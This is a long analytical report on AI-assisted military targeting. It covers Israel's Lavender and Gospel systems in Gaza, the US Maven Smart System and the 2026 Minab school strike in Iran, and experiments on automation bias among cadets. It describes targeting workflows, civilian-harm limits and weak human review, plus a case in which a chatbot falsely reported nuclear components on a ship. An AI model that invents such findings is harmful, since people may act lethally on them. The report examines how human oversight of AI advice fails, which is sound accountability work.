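Lavender rates people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Neither launches a weapon, so both are decision-support systems.

The fullest account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The data came from mass surveillance. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that would use phone contacts, social media, photographs and battlefield reports. A person's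 score might rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or because they often changed their phone or address, though many civilians change both in a war.

Human Rights Watch concluded from a 2023 talk by a Unit 8200 officer that Lavender probably relies on positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers label the records of people the army already suspects of being militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, because the army does not know which of them are militants. The algorithm finds features that are more common among the suspects and scores everyone else by how closely their data resemble the suspects' data. To treat a score as the probability that someone is a militant, the army would have to assume that its known suspects are a representative sample of all militants, and it is unlikely to have found them at random. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team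 that trained Lavender, said that the training data also included civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

Gospel, an Israeli army system, combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms into coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. The algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One looked in satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while Gospel produced 100 a day. In November 2023, the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

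### From a score to a bomb

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it entered the army's target bank. The table shows the process that Abraham's and the Post's sources described for suspected junior militants early in the war.

| Step | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
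| Listing | Scored residents | Chose the training data and set the score above which someone became a target |
| Checking | Displayed the recommendation | Examined the intelligence, or sometimes only confirmed that the target was male |
| Locating | Tracked phones and sent an alert when the target seemed to be home | Chose whom to track |
| Counting civilians | Estimated how many people were in the building | Set the number of civilian deaths the army would accept |
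| Attacking | Calculated the bomb's release point | Approved the strike, chose the bomb and flew the aircraft |

People therefore acted at every step, but the information they acted on could be poor. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a target entered his home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool of this kind, and warned that phone data alone cannot show that a particular person is in a particular place. One officer told Abraham about a target who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the house at three in the morning, the man had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families were in the building.

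The estimate of civilians was even rougher. If a house normally had ten residents and half the neighbourhood had left, the software estimated that five people were inside, although displaced families often crowd into the houses that remain. A soldier described a similar method to the Washington Post. For a campaign against about 50 buildings, analysts compared the number of phones in a district with its usual population, and a building turned green on the screen if its estimated occupancy was 25% of normal or less. If the 50 buildings normally held 20 people each, they could all have been green with 250 people still inside. The method also missed small children and anyone whose phone battery was dead.

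### The dispute over the 20-second check

A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, usually by voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Someone still had to estimate civilian harm before the strike, but B. thought he added only "a stamp of approval".

According to these officers, the army allowed this about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90% of them correct. If they checked 300 names, the true figure would probably lie between 87% and 93%. But "correct" apparently meant affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil government, so some of the 90% may not have been fighters either.

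The figure also applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time, and B. said officers attacked people with lower scores on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose a high cut-off gives 10,000 names, of which 1,000 are wrong. Lowering the cut-off adds another 10,000, of which 4,000 are wrong because weaker matches are less reliable. Now 25% of the names on the list are wrong, but officers may still believe the error rate is 10%.

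The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise describe the tools as a "very preliminary" part of the process.

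The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which the Unit 8200 officer described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The second part may well be true, because it describes what the directives require. Abraham's sources described what they did in practice, and officers can skip a required check.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, and its findings do not fully support either side. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target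 was male.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a paper mainly about an experiment with American cadets, concludes in a footnote that the reports of seconds-long decisions were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The footnote cites only the Post's investigation, which shows that many checks took much longer than 20 seconds. But the investigation also contains a second report of checks that only confirmed the target was male. It therefore weakens the claim that such checks were universal, but does not refute B.'s account of his own work.

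Given the number of names and staff, long checks probably could not have been the norm for junior targets. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak, and the Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If they had shared the whole list, each would have needed about six hours at three minutes a name, or 77 eight-hour shifts at five hours a name. A single officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have cleared the list in 26 shifts. However, not everyone on the list became the target of a strike, and the same soldiers also had to vet Gospel's proposals.

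The most likely explanation is that practice varied with the week, the unit and the target's rank. The witnesses also disagree about dates. One of Abraham's officers recalled that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but others say the army first approved automatic use of the list at about that time. Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so some may have spoken to both publications.

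The evidence better supports what Kahn and colleagues say about the commanders. Abraham's own sources said that people set the cut-off score, decided to pursue junior militants at home and dropped the requirement to read the intelligence. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch argued similarly in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the problem lay in both the technology and human decisions about how to use it.

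### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later disclosures have added cases and witnesses. However, IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, noted that the army had not let outsiders examine its systems, so nobody could establish exactly what they do. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 but had received no reply when it published its findings that September.

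An April report in Al-Quds (2025) described another tool, which analysed the sound of phone calls. Unit 8200 had hurriedly added AI to it and used it to find a Hamas commander. The tool gave only an approximate location, and Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023. The strike killed the commander and more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The army seems to have targeted the right man. If it failed to take proper precautions, the failure was in bombing an area because the software could not identify a building.

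*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, opened in Venice in September 2026. It draws on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many witnesses as in the Lavender article, though the same journalist collected the testimony for both. The Jerusalem Post responded with *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an interview about how the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage.

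In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discussed their June 2026 paper, in which they argue that Israel's use of Lavender systematically violates humanitarian law. They too rely largely on published journalism for the facts.

As evidence of the pressure for targets, Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day. B. likewise told Abraham that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets.

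### What a reviewer has to verify

The duty of precaution, which binds Israel as customary law, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. For a man whom Lavender has marked, a reviewer would have to answer at least these questions:

- Is this the right man? Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.
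- Is he a lawful target now? By the IDF's own account, he must belong to an organised armed group or be taking a direct part in hostilities. A police officer, a militant's brother or a man who left Hamas years ago would not normally qualify.
- Is he in the building at the moment of the strike?
- Who else is there, and would their deaths be excessive in relation to the advantage of killing him?
- Would waiting, or using a smaller bomb, spare some of them?

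Checking a target's sex can catch only one kind of mistake, in which the software has marked a woman. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong, then even if half of those were women, removing them would leave 50 wrongly marked men among 950 names, or about one in 19. B. said that most of Lavender's errors were men, typically because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check would not reliably protect boys either, and one source said that Lavender marked some minors.

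The best defence of the short check is that the law requires only what is feasible, not certainty. Human analysts also make mistakes, and an army at war cannot investigate tens of thousands of people as a court would. One of Abraham's sources argued that junior militants were not worth an officer's time. But a check can be feasible even when it is tedious. The Washington Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. If an officer could do this when the target was a man asleep at home, and did not, the officer had not done everything feasible, even if orders made looking unnecessary.

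The laws of war also require presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, though lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score does the reverse by creating a presumption that someone is a target. It concludes that acting on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny would violate the laws of war, and could be a war crime, if civilians are harmed. A high score may be a good reason to investigate someone, but treating the score itself as the finding of that investigation is a legal problem.

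### The limit on civilian deaths

Even an excellent reviewer would have had little influence over how many bystanders died, because commanders had already decided how many deaths to accept. Abraham reports that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant. B. remembered the limit starting at 15, falling to five and rising again. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. According to GDN Online's summary, it found that mid-ranking officers gained authority to order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, including strikes on ordinary fighters at home. According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

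In a hypothetical set of 1,000 strikes on homes, each home holds the target and ten other people, and 100 of the strikes are aimed at the wrong man. A reviewer who caught every mistake would stop those 100 strikes and save 1,100 people. The other 900 strikes would still kill up to 9,000 bystanders while staying within a limit of 15 per strike. A limit of five would have stopped all 1,000 strikes, provided that the estimates of who was inside were right. B. said that when the limit fell to five, his unit could hardly attack, because it could not bomb a house while the whole family was home.

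A numerical limit on civilian deaths is not unlawful in itself. Armies use such limits to decide which strikes a junior officer must refer to a more senior one for approval. An American general said in 2021 that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike in Iraq or Syria that might kill 15 civilians, and that the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander.

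Even when expected civilian deaths fall below the limit, the law requires an attacker to weigh them against the military advantage of the particular attack. Fifteen deaths might be defensible for one target and plainly excessive for another. Abraham's sources said that nobody made this comparison for junior militants, while the IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of each target. The army's reported choice of weapons counts against the IDF's account. Officers said they used unguided bombs on junior militants because guided ones were too expensive to waste on unimportant people. If the army considered these men too unimportant for a guided bomb, it is hard to see how killing one of them could justify the deaths of 15 of his relatives and neighbours.

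An officer with 20 seconds to review a strike could not have changed the limit on civilian deaths, because superiors had set it and the army's international law department had reportedly approved it. Reviewing strikes one at a time also does not show the total death toll. Ben Daniel argues that once an army produces thousands of targets, human approval of each strike reveals very little about who is being killed, or on what scale. Someone with the power to change the limit would have had to review it against a running count of the dead.

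### Whether such software could protect civilians

The IDF and others argue that better information makes attacks more careful. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that finding enemy weapons faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Despite his criticism, B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Software could also warn an officer that a phone had changed hands or that a family had returned to an empty house. If it saved an army a week of work on satellite photographs, the army could use some of that time to check who lived in the building.

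There is little sign that the Israeli army used the time that way. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the tools have been more about speed than accuracy. Mimran, the former military lawyer who had called the tools preliminary, told the Washington Post that they were a game-changer for pace but that he did not think they were for quality. Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce total civilian deaths. If software halved the civilian deaths in each strike but the army carried out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians would die.

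To show that the software improves compliance, the army would need to compare it with analysts working without it. Both could judge the same people, including some whose roles the army had established independently. The results would show the share of civilians wrongly marked at each cut-off score. The army could also publish how often reviewers rejected a recommendation, and compare predicted with actual civilian deaths while the limits stayed the same. A low rejection rate would prove little by itself, since both excellent software and careless reviewers would produce one.

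The last comparison depends on checks after each strike, which in earlier wars included listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped these checks for junior militants to save time, and The New York Times found that the army routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. For many of these strikes, the officers never learned whether the targeted man had died. The software's records might show how long each reviewer kept a file open and whether they looked at the evidence behind the score. An inquiry with access to these records could probably settle the argument about the 20 seconds.

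## AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. American forces had prepared that day's strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that can follow a target from the first picture to the strike order. The target file described the site as a military facility, so spending longer on the file might not have prevented the strike. The dispute over Gaza, by contrast, is mostly about how long officers spent on each target.

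### From a picture to a strike order

Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018. Palantir, an American data company, then became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the number of users at roughly 80,000. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

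CSIS and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed the system, describe roughly these steps:

1. Image-recognition software scans the pictures and puts a yellow box around anything it classes as a possible target.
2. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. An operator selects the target, and the software ranks the weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
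4. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
5. The operator sends the order and watches the result through the same system.

An early exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020 followed much the same order. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

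Public descriptions of Maven do not show at which step a lawyer must approve or what the lawyer sees, though Probasco mentions that soldiers in the exercises narrowed the candidates to lawful targets. In the US military, lawyers generally advise and commanders decide, so a legal objection may not stop a strike.

Maven also contains large language models. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the programme, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats both figures but cites no measurements to support them.

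### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon and is the source of the best-known figure for the system's efficiency. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

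This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares an exercise with a war and includes no count of targets per hour or of mistakes. The soldiers in Iraq also faced a real enemy who was trying to hide. Kahn and colleagues cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target accurately, but Probasco's comparison shows only a hundredfold cut in staff, from 2,000 to 20.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and nobody would be free to check anyone else's decisions.

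Software like this could plausibly improve review. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If Maven collects the data, analysts could spend much longer examining each target, unless their commanders ask for more targets instead.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has probably improved a good deal since then, but there seems to be no newer public figure for Maven.

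### The first day of the war

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

Nobody has published the time from detection to decision for these targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, and Kahn and colleagues give a similar range for getting information to senior commanders. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking the target. A fast pace of strikes on the first day would not prove that the checks were fast either, because planners can prepare a list of fixed sites long before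 a war.

Accounts also differ on what the language models did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is so close to the number of targets American forces struck that it may describe the output of the whole system. Semafor reports that Claude contributed "bits of data", and CSIS describes language models that answer questions and look for patterns. These are smaller roles than choosing targets, although a model's summary of a file can still mislead the person reading it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) adds that Maven now includes Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon was already replacing Claude because of its dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

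The Pentagon has not said publicly who approved the first day's targets or what those people had to check. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Pete Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the Minab site. Six months later, the department still had not answered publicly, citing its continuing investigation, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

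### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. On the morning of the attack, teachers had heard that the war had begun and were sending the children home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher who survived recalled that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16, and the second hit the building less than a minute later. Some pupils had taken shelter in the prayer room between the two missile strikes.

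Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Iranian state media at first reported 168 children and 14 adults. In April, a separate count by the local prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old foetus.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security notes that the fragments matched Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to operate. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that, within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. But President Trump blamed Iran in March, and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In July, the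 Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school had probably been separate from the base for about nine years. Commercial satellite images suggest that its walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the compound as a military site.

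One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who later prepared the strike never saw the note. Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

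The Pentagon's platform for developing targets offered another chance to find the mistake, with alerts prompting users to verify old intelligence again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

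Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. According to Torpey, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had trusted Maven too much. These users expected it to point out stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, but nobody has explained why.

### Whether AI was to blame

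Old data caused the mistake, and the published evidence indicates that no AI system invented it. Semafor's sources said in March that people were to blame, and officials at about that time thought an AI error unlikely. The later finding about Maven is consistent with this, because the officials said the software passed on a human error that people had expected it to catch.

Kahn and colleagues would call this an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because a machine has given no alert. Staff at Central Command seem to have trusted the absence of a warning much as the Patriot crews trusted a false one.

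Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may accurately describe the contract, since people familiar with it said the government is primarily responsible for data quality. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so such a check was technically possible. The features have reportedly found some anomalies. They would still have missed the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the analyst's system to Maven. Users who trusted Maven to find old records before it was able to may now check even less themselves.

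Maven may also have contributed by making the target list longer. CSIS estimates that without Maven, American forces could have struck about 100 targets on the first day. A compound in Minab might not have been among them, and if it had been, officers would have had more time to review it. This is conjecture, because nobody outside the military knows where the site ranked.

Torpey also describes a case in which, unlike at Minab, AI invented the information. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. A reviewer could have asked for the source of that report.Requesting the source of the Minab entry would have turned up a genuine intelligence record that was several years out of date.

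Several facts that would help to settle AI's share of the blame are not public:

- who approved the strike, whether a lawyer saw the file, and whether either knew how old the information was;
- whether Claude, Grok or any other language model processed the entry;
- whether the platform that gave the alerts was part of Maven or separate from it. If it was part of Maven, some users ignored the very warnings that others expected from it.

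### The check that would have caught it

Reviewers were unlikely to catch this error at final approval. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. A second officer with the same file would probably have approved the target too.

The best chance to remove the school from the target list was in 2019. If the analyst's remarks had gone into the targeting database then, someone could have removed the school years before the war, with no time pressure. The next best chance was the age alert. The military could have made it block an entry until an analyst had looked at a recent image, so that nobody could dismiss the alert to save time.

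Such a rule would have been practical. If comparing two images takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working one eight-hour shift. Checking only the entries with old intelligence would take less time. The school was also a fixed building that posed no threat, so striking it a day later would have done the Americans little harm.

This bears on the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded within two weeks that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify "went beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, the Americans had known of a substantial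 risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

A senior American official had told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". That does not rebut a finding of recklessness, which does not require a wish to kill children. If the reports about the alerts are accurate, they support the mission's conclusion, because someone who dismisses a warning that intelligence is old knows that it may be wrong.

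### An inquiry that few people can read

To learn from a strike, the military normally follows two quick stages of damage assessment with a third, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage for this strike. A US official said that a separate investigation, led from outside Central Command, had replaced it and that the two could not happen together, but one of CNN's sources disagreed.

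That investigation went to Central Command in April. The official said it had been delayed since then because failures that went back years needed further examination. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although American commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information to avoid another mistake. Keeping a known fault in the target database from the people who use it is much harder to justify than the secrecy an independent investigator may well need to protect witnesses.

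*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The same month, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) published a letter asking what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list. According to *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece in Truthdig, a bipartisan group of senators also tried to use the annual defence bill to withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the civilian harm investigations. The report was still unpublished in late September.

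### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI and human rights. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

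The military does not seem to have replied to the witnesses. In its 2023 AI strategy, it aimed for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), and in its 2026 strategy it called for redesigning military work around AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover Maven, which is not a weapon.

The argument in the military's favor is that speed and precision can improve together. CSIS argues that Maven can accelerate decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack reduced the time for further confirmation at Minab.

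*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia, before the war with Iran. It found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, and it found no evidence that the software had made strikes safer. The rise alone does not prove that Maven caused the harm, since the number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time. But if the military claims that Maven makes strikes more precise, it should be able to produce figures that support the claim.

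Mysyshyn's warning fits part of what happened at Minab, where targeting moved faster than verification on the first day of the war. But the record had already been wrong for years before then, when there was no time pressure. Slowing the final decision would help only if someone was assigned to check old records, and the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did that kind of work.

### Fewer people to do the checking

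The Pentagon's civilian harm teams advise on how to avoid killing civilians and examine what went wrong when strikes kill them. Their staff had fallen by roughly 90% over recent years to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Torpey. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

ProPublica attributes the cuts to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". It interviewed a former targeting specialist who had advised the new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The specialist lost that job in spring 2025, and the Pentagon dissolved the wider civilian protection mission.

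Hegseth removed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. The removals may have made some of the lawyers who review targets more reluctant to object, though they did not reduce the number of those lawyers. No public figure appears to exist for how many lawyers worked on the Iranian target list, or how many targets they questioned.

The Pentagon's operational test office has also shrunk since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half. The later budget request would remove two-thirds of its funding. A realistic test of Maven could have included some out-of-date entries, to see whether the software flagged them and what users did if it didn't. It might have shown that users expected warnings the system did not give.

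On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg announced that Maven would become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget. For the 2027 financial year, the department has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network.

A larger civilian harm team might not have found the school, because commanders could have excluded the team or ignored its advice. But given two working weeks before the war, one person could have spent just under five minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Ten people could have spent 48 minutes on each, ample time to check a recent satellite image and search for the address online.

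## Experiments on people who check AI advice

Neither the Israeli nor the American military seems to have published how often its reviewers catch a wrong target. Outsiders can rarely work this out, because they don't know which targets were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know which AI advice is wrong, so they can count the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

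Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults on a simple military task, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Michael Horowitz is the official who explained the Pentagon's directive to reporters in 2023.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They compared the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten timed rounds. They had ten seconds in each easier round and seven in each harder one, where one of the features was hidden.

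Once a participant had answered, a "team member" offered advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it;
- the advice was either right or wrong.

That makes eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

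People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended partly on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

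Changing an answer could be the right choice, since half of the advice was right. Many participants also had little reason to stick with their first answer. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

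The cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. The public did so in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, the paper gives much higher rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Most of the difference comes from the denominators. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice, right or wrong. (Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 such rounds.) The advice was right in about half of these rounds, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are about twice as high. The adjusted rates are more useful to an army that wants to know what happens when its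 software makes a mistake.

The same arithmetic makes the paper's figures for algorithm aversion doubtful. They are 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if right advice came up in only about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" mean that cadets rejected it in nearly 90% of those trials, which is hard to believe.

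More likely, the count includes people who already agreed with the advice. They kept their answer because they had no reason to change it, and the researchers' coding counted this as rejecting the advice. The paper describes a filter that would have removed these people by keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals match the number of trials without that filter.

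The practice scores, 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public, allow a rough correction. If the cadets were equally accurate in the timed rounds, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials where the advice was right. In the other 59, where they needed correcting, they refused the advice about 30 times, or half the time. The same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 80% for the public. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, which the published comparison would hide. But people probably do worse under time pressure than in practice, so these figures are only a guide. The 45% figure is not a sound measure of distrust in AI.

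The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the matched public hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response would be sensible if the description were true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the label was uninformative. A manufacturer's assurances could sway an officer in the same way.

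### How far the results reach

The participants were students who took a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with a median time of 12 minutes. Fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited completed it. Nobody's life depended on their answers, and no commander was pressing them for more targets. Experienced targeting officers might do better because they know the work, or worse because they have already approved thousands of the software's suggestions.

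The comparison with the public has problems too. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people became much more familiar with AI in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for the aeroplanes, but the experiment also tests how people treat advice from an AI. The cadets were also all at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries.

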